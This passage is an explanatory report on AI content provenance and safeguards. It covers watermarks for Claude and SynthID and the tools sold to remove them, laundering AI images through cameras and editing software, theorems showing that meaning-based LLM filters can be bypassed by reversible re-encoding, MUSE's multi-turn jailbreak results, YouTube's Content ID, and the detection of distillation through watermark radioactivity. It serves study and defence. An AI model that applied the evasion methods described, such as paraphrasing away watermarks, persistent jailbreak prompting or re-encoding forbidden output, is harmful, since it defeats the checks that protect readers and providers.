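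In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined thirteen companies whose tools generate images, video or audio, and ran 243 tests. Seven of the companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector, even though new laws in California and the EU had just begun to require detection tools. Only one of the other six companies had a detector that correctly identified every image from its own generator. Missing these images is a more basic failure than losing a mark in an unusual conversion, because each company controlled both the mark and the detector.

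### Claude's text watermark and the market for removers

Text watermarks reached a mass audience in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* raised the concern that a press office's release, written by a person and only cleaned up by Claude, could carry an AI signature.

Tools advertised as removing the watermark appeared within days. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), summarising reporting by the security site Bleeping Computer, describes new websites, older services for evading AI detection, and a project on the code-sharing site GitHub that had more than 4,500 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks. Many of these tools strip metadata or hidden characters. Removing a watermark carried in the choice of words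 would take substantial rewriting, and the developer of one tool admitted that this part didn't work yet.

On 14 August, a day after SC Media's report, Anthropic explained that its watermark adds nothing to the text and uses no hidden characters. A tool that deletes hidden characters therefore leaves Claude's watermark intact. Stripping metadata removes a separate mark, the Content Credentials that Claude attaches to files such as PNG and JPEG images.

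Anthropic says that light editing probably leaves some of the watermark, while a rewrite that replaces every word removes all of it. The company adds that it is arguable whether text can still count as AI-generated after such a rewrite. That argument works when a person rewrites the text, but not when another language model does, because an AI has then still chosen every word. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* notes that Anthropic has published no percentages for how much of the watermark survives editing. The closest substitute is laboratory work on SynthID-Text, the scheme on which Claude's watermark is based. In Liang and colleagues' tests, a moderate paraphrase cut SynthID-Text's detection rate from nearly 100% to about 50%.

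Whether the press offices' worry is justified depends on how much Claude changes. If it corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and the detector may not register the few corrections. Heavier editing makes the watermark detectable, but the detector can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited. A positive result therefore shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. Anyone who treats it as proof of authorship will sometimes accuse a person who wrote a first draft and asked for help with it.

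The detection service that Anthropic promised in August is now in private preview, according to its help page. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some businesses that have to check their own Claude outputs. The public can check only files, using a free tool that reads Content Credentials. OpenAI likewise opens its image and audio checks to the public but restricts text checks to approved organisations, according to *Content provenance*, its guide for developers.

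This restriction helps explain why a text-watermark remover that does nothing can sell as well as one that works, since most customers have no way to check the result. They can check when the watermark is visible. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 put a visible logo on every clip in 2025, and websites soon offered to erase it. *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* (404 Media) reports that all three removers tested worked. The 4,500 stars are evidence of demand for a text-watermark remover, but not evidence that it removes the watermark.

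Wider access to the detector would show which tools are useless, but it would also let people building better ones test every change against it. Partly for this reason, OpenAI limits the number of checks, and its guide forbids repeated queries aimed at removing a watermark. Keeping the detector private slows the people building these tools, but it also prevents ordinary readers from checking an article they suspect.

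### Genuine credentials on false content

Conversion through the analog hole can also give AI-generated content a credential that makes it look authentic. Some Nikon, Leica and Sony cameras sign their photographs with C2PA metadata. In the simplest case, one of these cameras photographs an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and signs the new file. The signature is genuine because the camera did take the photograph, but it doesn't show whether the subject was a real scene or a display. The new file lacks the original picture's metadata, and the watermark may not survive either, as the EBU's photograph of a screen showed. The file can therefore have a valid camera credential and no detectable trace of AI.

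Careful examination might reveal moiré or a slight distortion, but the credential offers little help. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, which summarises the company's report on media integrity, concludes that conventional offline cameras can't provide high-confidence provenance, and recommends a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware. An enclave makes it harder to steal the camera's key or sign a file that the camera didn't capture, but it doesn't control what the camera is pointed at.

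The second route is through editing software. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, March 2026) showed that one file can carry both a valid manifest describing a human edit and a watermark identifying the file as AI-generated. Both pass verification because they are checked independently. This doesn't involve forging a signature or breaking any cryptography, since the C2PA specification doesn't require a valid manifest to disclose that a picture came from an AI system.

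Their proposed remedy is to read both marks and compare them. The possible results are as follows.

| | AI watermark found | No AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid manifest** | Consistent if the manifest discloses AI; contradictory if it doesn't | The manifest is the only evidence |
| **No valid manifest** | Evidence of AI origin, but no history | No evidence either way |

Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 pictures, added a 256-bit watermark to them and prepared four versions of each, one for each situation they tested. They made another 1,500 contradictory files by compressing the pictures, cropping them or imitating a screenshot before signing. Their joint check classified all 3,500 files correctly. It counted a watermark as present when about 192 or more of the 256 bits were correct. Random bits would match 128 on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold is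 eight standard deviations above chance and accidental matches should be extremely rare.

The perfect score mostly confirms that the watermark survived mild edits, because the classification follows automatically once software has read both marks. The researchers also used certificates they had issued to themselves. A validator can report a manifest signed with one as valid even if the signer is not trusted, and OpenAI's checking tool reports "valid" and "trusted" separately. The experiment therefore shows that the rules permit the contradiction, but not how often well-known editing programs would produce it with a trusted certificate.

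A contradiction between the two marks doesn't show which one is misleading. If Aloshdenny's claim about inserting watermarks is right, a genuine photograph with a genuine camera manifest could also carry an AI watermark, and the joint check would put it in the same category as a laundered fake. The check also can't help with the photographed screen, because the manifest is the only evidence in that case.

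Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed service that compared the two marks when they wrote. OpenAI's tool, released two months later, reads both but reports them separately and gives no overall verdict. A user who knows what to look for could notice the contradiction, but one who sees only a valid manifest could be reassured. Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that this false confidence in content marked as genuine may leave people worse off than before.

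Microsoft is more optimistic about combining marks, provided that they are linked. It finds that high-confidence validation is possible when a system creates and signs the manifest in a high-security environment, or when a watermark serves as a soft binding to such a manifest. This link would also help against laundering, because if a picture's watermark leads to the generator's original manifest, that more detailed record would contradict a later manifest that omits the AI origin. Microsoft doesn't consider fingerprints reliable enough for high-confidence validation, though they can help a human investigator.

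Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so its support for signed manifests is unsurprising, but it acknowledges the weaknesses. It warns of attacks that make real content look synthetic and synthetic content look real, and that visible watermarks without a secure record may discourage people from checking further. Its "high confidence" applies to claims about a file's origin and edits. A picture with a fully accurate signed history can still mislead, as the photographed screen does.

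### What a missing mark means

Many generators do not add provenance marks. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey of AI image generators in which only 38% had adequate watermarking and 18% supported C2PA-style labelling. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that OpenAI's marks cannot help identify images from less scrupulous sources. Google's wider detector still does not cover most open-source models, according to Voss.

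A calculation shows how much this gap weakens a negative result. Let *a* be the share of pictures under suspicion that really are AI-generated, *c* the share of those in which the detector finds a mark, and *f* the false positive rate. If the detector finds nothing, the probability that the picture is AI-generated is

P = a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − f)].

Suppose that half the pictures are AI-generated and that the false positive rate is one in a thousand.

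| Share of AI pictures in which the detector finds a mark | Chance of AI origin if it finds one | Chance of AI origin if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 47% |
| 38% | 99.7% | 38% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 9% |

If 38% of AI pictures carry a readable mark, a negative result lowers the chance of AI origin only from 50% to 38%, while a positive one raises it almost to certainty. Schenk likewise tells fact-checkers that a SynthID watermark is a very strong indicator, and that its absence may only mean that somebody used a different tool. The survey's 38% is a share of generators, though, and the largest ones produce far more pictures than the others, so the real share of AI pictures with a readable mark could be well above or below it.

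Positive results are also less reliable when most pictures are genuine. If only one picture in a hundred is AI-generated and the detector finds marks in 38% of those, about a fifth of its positive results are false alarms. A platform that scans every upload may be close to this situation, while a newsroom that checks only suspicious pictures sees a higher share of AI-generated ones.

The share *c* varies among users. Most people use a popular generator and never think about marks, so their pictures will usually have one. Someone planning a deception can pick a generator that adds none, or convert the picture until the mark is gone. As popular generators improve their marking, a missing mark becomes better evidence that an average picture wasn't AI-generated, but it still provides almost no evidence about a picture that someone deliberately disguised. Readers may mistakenly give a missing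 mark the same weight in both cases.

One could try to fill the gap with detectors that need no mark. In 2026, Nvidia introduced one for video that looks for statistical traces of generation and is meant to work across many models. The EBU's journalists reported mixed results with the demonstration version.

A check can find no mark even in content that the company's own model made. OpenAI says this can happen because the metadata was stripped, the watermark degraded, the content came from an older model, or it was made before the marks existed. Anthropic says six of its older models may not mark text reliably when a developer changes the settings that control the randomness of word choice.

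A missing mark can be evidence that a particular generator didn't make an image, but only if the file's history is known. Suppose a business has an original image file and knows that nobody has altered it. If the generator marks every image it makes and a reliable detector finds no mark, that generator probably didn't make the file. Someone looking at a reposted picture can't draw the same conclusion because they don't know what has happened to the file since it was made.

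## Content filters when the same content changes form

A provenance mark has to last for as long as people pass the content around, but a content filter acts only once, when a user sends a request, when the model is about to release its answer, or when someone uploads a file to a platform. After the content passes the filter, the filter can no longer affect it, no matter what people do to it.

Conversion matters when it happens before or during filtering. A filter can fail when it checks content in one form and the reader can recover it in another. For example, software that reads only typed text cannot check a voice message, although the listener hears every word.

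### What a filter of meaning cannot recognise

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter as a function that returns permitted text unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted substitute, such as a refusal. Its main result is that if a consistent filter decides by meaning and forbids a text, it must also forbid any re-expression of that text that the recipient can reverse, since the recipient ends up with the same content.

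The theorem assumes that the model can re-express its output by any reversible rule the user specifies, and that the filter's operator doesn't know which rules the user can reverse. Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. Swapping any permitted text with a forbidden one is a reversible rule, so the permitted text might be the forbidden one in another form, and a consistent filter has to block it. The same argument applies to every permitted text, so a consistent filter must block either everything or nothing.

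The proof is valid, but it allows any pairing of texts, including one where a table arbitrarily matches a weather report to a forbidden text. A reader with that table already has the forbidden text and gains nothing from the weather report. The practical danger comes from rules short enough to share without sharing the content. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that models in 2023 often made mistakes when following complicated instructions, though they expected software tools to compensate. An operator could instead release only answers from a pre-approved list, which would be safe but would make a chatbot far less useful.

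Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that some computations have no shortcut, which is a standard assumption in cryptography, and that the filter is weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that anyone who had an equally powerful filter they trusted could use it in place of the model.

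Ball and colleagues' theorem about filtering answers holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But it relies on a definition of harm constructed for the proof, which neither the model nor the filter can consult. Most filters in use look for harm that a human reviewer could recognise, so the theorem is less relevant to them. It may matter more as answers become harder to assess. They give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients.

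Another of their theorems connects filters with watermarks. Some filters rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it, to try to remove whatever makes it harmful. If a watermark can withstand a certain class of edits, then for some models there are harmful prompts that withstand a filter limited to those edits. Progress on robust watermarks would therefore reveal more limits of this kind of filter.

Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. Their example is a 2016 theft of over $60 million, in which the thief exploited a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that filters on existing models fail often.

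Despite these theorems, an imperfect filter can still be worth having. No virus scanner recognises every malicious program, and companies still run them. Glukhov and colleagues similarly recommend treating filtering as a computer security problem, where engineers control access and monitor users to reduce risks they can't eliminate. A filter that makes misuse slower and easier to notice will stop many casual users. Whether it stops a determined one depends on how much effort that person will spend, which these theorems don't measure.

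### Safeguards compared across media

Most published tests measure blocking by the filter together with refusals by the model. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several media, separates system-level refusals, in which the service blocks a request and returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, in which the model itself declines.

The most direct comparison comes from *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on 200 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, presenting each request in every medium each model accepts. Software converted the requests to speech, images of the text, or videos combining the two. The table shows how often the models refused.

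| Form of the request | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 97% | 99% | 92% | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Image | 97% | 96% | 96% | 94% | 71% | 96% |
| Audio | 95% | 99% | 95% | 93% | not accepted | not accepted |
| Video with sound included | 94% | 92% | 92% | 91% | not accepted | not accepted |
| Video with sound on a separate track | 98% | 94% | 93% | 90% | not accepted | not accepted |

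With 200 requests, chance can produce differences of two or three points, so the medium made little difference for most models. None of GPT-4o's valid answers to the pictures fully complied, even though its 71% looks like an exception. The refusal rate excludes empty responses, which the provider's own filter can cause.

Persistence affected compliance far more than medium did. The models fully complied with an average of 3.1% of requests sent once as plain text. Three automated procedures that kept trying for up to ten turns raised this to between 28% and 75%. For two of the three, Wang and colleagues also tested a version that switched media between turns. Average compliance was slightly lower with switching, at about 24% for both, and switching did not reliably help the attacker in any of 24 paired comparisons.

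These results cover only pictures and recordings that kept the wording of the written request, so they don't show how well a model judges a photograph whose harmful content isn't in words. The compliance rates may also be somewhat overstated, because in a sample from the longer conversations, human reviewers agreed with only 58% of the automated judge's verdicts of full compliance.

Google's published tests suggest that safeguards for text and images don't always improve together. The *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card*, from March 2026, compares that small model with its predecessor on automated safety tests, where a lower score is better. The score fell by 1.18 percentage points for text, 1.84 for tests in several languages and 21.7 for questions about images. The score appears to be the share of answers that break Google's policies. If so, the older model broke them in more than a fifth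 of the image tests. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* shows little change between that larger model and its predecessor, with a rise of 0.10 points for text and a fall of 0.33 for images.

Translation can expose a similar gap. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, for a model released in July 2026, reports a fall of 1.35 points in the text tests and 5.45 in the multilingual tests, so the older model had more room for improvement across languages than in text. Because these cards give only changes, not absolute levels, readers can't tell which medium is now the weakest.

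A safeguard can also depend too much on particular words. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) found that image models trained to refuse a concept under its usual name often failed to refuse it under a rarer one, and that a developer unaware of the rarer name could not have tested for this.

### Judging everything in one form

When a filter and a reader deal with different forms of the same content, an obvious remedy is to convert everything into one form before judging it. OpenAI did this for speech in 2024 by running its existing text moderation on transcripts of what users said and what the model said back, according to its *GPT-4o System Card*. One filter could then serve both text and speech, and any improvement to it applied to both.

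A filter that reads transcripts can't detect whether a speaker is imitating somebody, and it depends on the transcript being accurate. In *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that a newer voice model spoke nonsense two or three times in about two weeks while the log showed a normal answer. This is one person's account, and the logged transcript may not be the text that OpenAI's filter checks, but a filter reading that log would have missed the nonsense.

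Live speech also creates a timing problem. A service can hold back a written answer until the filter has checked all of it, but long pauses would disrupt a conversation. For its GPT-Live-1 voice models, OpenAI checks both the user's and the model's speech as the conversation unfolds. The system can steer or interrupt a response or play a spoken safety message, though the listener will already have heard anything said before an interruption. OpenAI intends these safeguards to match those for text.

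In one evaluation in *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026), a model extracts the text from an image and then decides whether the request is safe. This works when the image contains writing, but a scene without words would need a description, and a description omits details.

The common form can also be a representation inside the model. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses text alone to find the direction in a model's internal numbers that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. It then applies that direction to images and video without a transcript. The method can work only to the extent that the model represents harmful pictures and harmful sentences in similar ways, and it requires access to the model's internals.

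### How Content ID recognises a copy

Platforms that accept uploads have dealt with altered copies for much longer. YouTube introduced its copyright filter, Content ID, in 2007. Rights holders supply reference files, YouTube stores fingerprints of them, and the software compares every upload with those fingerprints. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, a match with a whole video or a segment automatically creates a claim, which can block the video, direct its advertising revenue to the claimant or only track its audience.

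A 2014 patent by Google employees describes a two-stage method for identifying music. The software first looks for the same recording, using features of the sound that compression mostly preserves. If it finds none, it compares the melody, which can identify a new performance with different singers and instruments. The melody fingerprint depends on the composition rather than the audio signal, so it can survive a change that replaces every sample of the recording.

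In 2025, Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Only 4,454 rights holders used the system, yet they accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. They chose to earn money from the video in over 90% of claims, which makes the filter more tolerable because most matched videos stay online.

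YouTube uploaders disputed 0.51% of the claims, about 12.8 million, and won 67% of those disputes. About 8.7 million claims failed, or 0.35% of the total. YouTube counts a dispute as won when the claimant gives up the claim or doesn't answer within 30 days, so the failed claims probably include some valid ones.

The number of mistaken claims could still be much higher, because many uploaders don't dispute them. The claimant is the first to review a dispute, and an uploader who persists may eventually face a formal removal request. The digital-rights group EFF argues that a low dispute rate is not evidence of accuracy, because creators fear losing their channels if they challenge a claim.

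In an independent test reported in *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos containing music whose legal status they had established. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. These rates describe a test collection and do not mean that 45% of all claims on YouTube are wrong, but they are far too high to be consistent with nearly every undisputed claim being correct.

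Bechtold and colleagues call the matching technology advanced and attribute the errors mainly to YouTube's rules about who may use the system. Smaller labels' music often went unflagged, while "copyright trolls" claimed works they had no right to claim. The software also failed to account for works that are under copyright in some countries but not in others. Figures for 2024 are consistent with this explanation. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders were more than twice as likely to dispute manual claims as automated ones.

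YouTube says one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. A news channel once supplied a broadcast containing NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then made claims against other channels with the same footage, including NASA's. The software had recognised the footage correctly but had no record that it was in the public domain. TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* describes a similar case from 2018, in which Content ID claimed a German music professor's video within three minutes. He then opened a test account for more copyright-free music, and the claims continued.

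Restricting access limits this kind of abuse but excludes small rights holders, who must use a public removal form instead. In 2025, YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of requests made through the form to be probable false claims of ownership. Human reviewers miss some bad requests. *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that an AI music company got a musician's own recording of a Bulgarian folk song taken down. The company later withdrew its claim.

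### Known images of abuse

Platforms use a related method against images of child sexual abuse. Investigators or trained analysts confirm that an image is illegal. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children then share a hash of it, so platforms can look for copies without holding the image.

Catching altered copies of a picture requires a perceptual hash. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, for example, reduces a picture to a short list of numbers describing its broad pattern of light and dark. Resizing or recompressing the picture changes these numbers only slightly, so the software reports a match when two lists are close enough. A looser threshold finds more altered copies but also produces more false matches. Because a false match could lead to a police report, a person should check the image before anyone acts on the match.

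### Known works and new content

When a filter compares uploads with stored examples, people have already decided what it should look for. The software only has to measure how close an upload is to an example, and engineers can test that by altering known files and counting the matches. New content has no stored example, so the filter has to determine what the content means and whether the context makes it acceptable. In 2022, *The New York Times* reported that Google had closed a father's account after a classifier for previously unseen images flagged photographs of his toddler taken for a doctor.

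Filters for imitations of real people rely partly on recognition and partly on judgment. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, announced on 4 December 2026 that YouTube would scan for AI-generated singing that simulates a participating artist's voice. The scan looks for a known voice, even if the song is new. The artist then decides whether to request removal, so the judgment about a parody or tribute is left to someone who is hardly neutral. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, describes how YouTube already handles likeness complaints alongside copyright claims. These complaints can block a video but can't give the complainant a share of its revenue, the compromise that keeps most matched music online.

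Content filters work only if whoever controls the platform or model agrees to use them. YouTube built Content ID under pressure from media companies, and EU copyright law now pushes large platforms towards filtering by making them liable for some of what their users upload. A site that doesn't face such pressure can accept a file that YouTube would block. Among AI models, *UniSAFE* found robust safeguards in the leading commercial ones it tested and no sign of a working safety filter in any of the open-source ones. Even if a developer adds a filter to an open model, people who run the model on their own computers can remove it.

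## Restrictions on use when outputs train another model

Usage restrictions apply after the provider has released an answer, when content filters no longer can. AI companies commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the companies' outputs. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) name OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (for its Llama models) as examples.

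### Whom a restriction binds

If a customer trains a rival model against the provider's terms, the provider can close the account or sue for breach of contract. Someone who downloads the same answers from a public forum hasn't agreed to those terms. A model licence likewise binds people who download the model and accept the licence, but not someone who only finds the model's outputs. The licensor also has no account to close, because the model runs on other people's computers.

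Copyright applies even to people who never agreed to a provider's terms, but it may not help the provider. Text without a human author generally has no copyright in the United States, and courts are still deciding whether training on copyrighted works infringes copyright.

A publisher can also attach a machine-readable "do not train" signal. The South China Morning Post puts one in the metadata of its web articles, including Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. A field set to 1 reserves the right to mine the text, and a second field links to the newspaper's terms. In the EU, such a signal can legally bind people who never signed a contract. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* that EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining that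 might cover AI training, but only if the developer has lawful access and the rights holder hasn't opted out.

Like other metadata, however, the signal is lost when someone copies the text into another page. Publishers also cannot easily tell whether developers respect the original signal. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but Li and colleagues doubt the summary will be detailed enough for rights holders to enforce an opt-out.

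### From outputs to weights and back

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation transforms the outputs more than translation does. Training uses the teacher's answers to adjust the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the developer can then delete the answers. The student then writes new text about other subjects, so metadata, fingerprints and logs from the teacher's answers have nothing left to match.

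A text watermark biases the teacher model's word choice, and a student model trained on the teacher's outputs picks up that bias. If a key makes the teacher favour "overcast" after "cold and", and that phrase is common in the training text, the student learns to favour "overcast" there too, even without the key. Researchers call this inherited trace "radioactivity".

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. A Llama 2 chat model wrote 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens, with the KGW watermark seeded by the two preceding tokens. The researchers mixed marked and unmarked pairs in six proportions, from 0% to 100% marked, and trained an older Llama model on each mixture.

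The ordinary detector did poorly on the students' text because the trace was faint. Sander and colleagues therefore scored hundreds of thousands of tokens and counted only word sequences that the teacher's watermark was likely to have influenced. When they had the student's weights, they used a more sensitive "reading mode", in which they fed watermarked text through the student and checked at each position whether it predicted a word the watermark favoured.

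They reported results as *p*-values, the probability that a model not trained on marked text would score so high by chance. When the tester had the exact text used in training and 1% of it was marked, the *p*-value was below 10⁻³⁰ with access to the weights and below 10⁻¹⁰ through a chat interface. A provider usually doesn't know which of its outputs a rival used. Without that knowledge, about 5% of the training text had to be marked for the *p*-value to fall below 10⁻⁵ with access to the weights, and about 10% without access.

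These tiny probabilities are reliable only if the test is sound. The prompts contain watermarked text, and a model may repeat favoured words from its prompt. Before the researchers excluded such repetitions, models that had never seen watermarked data got an average *p*-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the chat setting, which would have made an innocent developer's guilt seem certain. After the correction the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a sound test should give for such models. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) identifies another source of false alarms. If the watermark's bias isn't applied token by token, an innocent model that writes much like the teacher will predict favoured words too often.

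*Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple safeguard by rerunning the test with many random, unused keys and ranking the real key among them. If the real key comes first among 1,000, the *p*-value is one in 1,000, whatever quirks the model has.

### Paraphrase and the length of the window

A developer who wants to hide distillation can paraphrase the teacher's answers before training on them. Pan and colleagues tested this by using the paraphraser Dipper to rewrite 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from the model GLM-4-9b. The table gives median *p*-values for one student, Llama-7b.

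| Watermark | Preceding tokens in the seed | Tokens tested | Trained on the original answers | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 0.00001 |
| KGW | 1 | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 0.0000001 |
| KGW | 2 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text | 0 | 3,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 |
| SynthID-Text | 1 | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.02 |
| SynthID-Text | 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

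Paraphrasing weakened the watermark's trace in every configuration and left clear evidence only for KGW with the two shortest windows. Pan and colleagues also tried two methods that first infer which words the watermark favours. Both returned the *p*-values to the level of unmarked models in every configuration, and one preserved nearly all of what the student model had learned.

In the column for the original answers, SynthID-Text left no detectable trace with only two preceding tokens in the seed, even though nobody had tried to remove it. A student model learns the watermark's preferences by training on the same runs of words repeatedly, and longer runs recur less often. Sander and colleagues had seen the same effect with KGW. When they lengthened the window from two tokens to four, the typical *p*-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.04, although all the training text was marked. The published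 SynthID-Text scheme uses four tokens. A watermark designed to identify a chatbot's articles may therefore be nearly useless for identifying a model trained on them.

This conclusion is tentative for two reasons. First, the SynthID-Text test seems to have been biased against detecting a watermark, since unmarked students got a median *p*-value of 0.99 instead of the roughly 0.5 expected from a sound test. The distilled student's 0.58 may therefore hide a weak trace of the watermark. Second, real distillation campaigns can collect many millions of answers, and even long runs of words recur more often in that many answers than in 200,000.

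Providers could also design watermarks for student models to learn. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a text watermark from Meta whose signal carries over to student models through distillation. The method in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) uses a stand-in for the student to choose the tokens that will be easiest to detect after training. Xu and Robey report stronger detection with less damage to the teacher's answers than earlier methods.

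### Dilution

Mixing marked text with other data weakens the trace more gradually than paraphrasing does. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a model paraphrase documents about fictional events under secret keys, mixed the paraphrases into web text, and trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on the result. Marked text made up about 0.05% to 6.3% of the 131 million tokens. At high exposure, the test perfectly distinguished models trained on marked documents from those trained on unmarked versions, though the perfect score at the highest exposure rests on only two marked and two unmarked trials. At the lowest exposure, the test did little better than guessing. The method also needs the trained model's predictions for each token, which many commercial services don't provide.

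Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, avoid that requirement. They edit documents so that randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often than usual, then look for those pairs in the student model's text. They detected the watermark at a *p*-value below 0.01 with less than 5% of tokens marked. Such a result justifies a closer look, but at a threshold of 0.01, a provider that tested a hundred models not trained on the marked documents would expect to flag one.

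A second round of training also weakens the trace. Sander and colleagues took a student model whose first training data were 10% watermarked and trained it again on text written by people. The *p*-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence that the model was trained on watermarked text.

### Auditing a model for marked documents

Li and colleagues insert invisible characters between a document's words without changing the wording. Each mark has two parts, a cue and a reply. To audit a model, the document's owner submits a passage containing the cue and checks whether the model produces the reply, which it would not be expected to do unless it had trained on the marked documents. The owner picks the mark at random from a set of candidates and leaves the rest unused, so the audit can compare the real mark with marks that no model has trained on.

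The researchers trained Llama 2 and Mistral on collections of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, usually including 40 marked documents. The audit detected 29 of 30 marks (96.7%), and none of the unused marks produced a reply in more than 100,000 attempts. Adding unmarked documents didn't steadily reduce detection, even when marked ones made up only 0.25% of the collection. Models apparently retain a memorised odd sequence better than a slight preference among ordinary words.

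A developer who knows about the invisible characters can easily delete them, which removes the mark. Otherwise they will probably stay in the data, since they survived six standard pipelines for cleaning training data. The audit covers only fine-tuning, the extra training of an existing model on a small dataset, and the trace may be weaker after large-scale training from scratch.

### Image watermarks across generations of models

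Image generators raise the same question because developers train them on pictures scraped from the web, many of which now come from other generators. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) trained second models on the watermarked output of first ones. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, detection of three watermarks fell from 100% in the first model's pictures to 1% in the second's, which is the false positive rate. Detection was no better when they trained the second model on a single marked picture for 800 rounds. One of the three watermarks was Tree-Ring, which often survives redrawing.

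Stable Diffusion learns by adding noise to compressed versions of pictures and then removing it. The three watermarks survived the compression, so the researchers conclude that the learning process itself erased them. They had more success with generators that build a picture token by token, as a language model builds a sentence. They detected WIAR, their own watermark for these generators, in 90–97% of the first model's pictures and 29–38% of the second's.

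A detection rate of 36% is too low to judge a single picture reliably, but it is high enough to judge a model from several pictures. Suppose an investigator generates 20 pictures with the suspect model and accuses its developer only if the detector flags at least three. If the pictures are independent, this test would accuse an innocent developer about once in 1,000 tries and a guilty one about 99% of the time.

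WIAR's trace vanished when the second model was of a different type. *BitMark* (2025) describes a watermark that alters coarse and fine features of a picture together. It remained detectable in 99.7% of pictures from a second model of the same type and in 96.9% of those from a retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is a different type.

*Watermark Degradation Across Model Iterations*, a June 2026 study from the German information security research centre CISPA, followed watermarks through several rounds in which each new model trained on pictures from the previous one. It combined weak signals from many pictures into one statistical test. One watermark stayed highly detectable in later generations even when marked pictures made up only 1% of the training data. Others faded severely and had a finite lifetime. Persistence thus depends on the design of the watermark, and a provider can't assume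 that one shown to survive cropping or compression will also survive retraining.

### The distillation accusations

In January 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. The most detailed public accusation came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

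The evidence came from the provider, Anthropic, which cites IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and reports from industry partners. It says some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. The case is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic published totals and descriptions, not the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and used the accusation to argue for export controls on chips.

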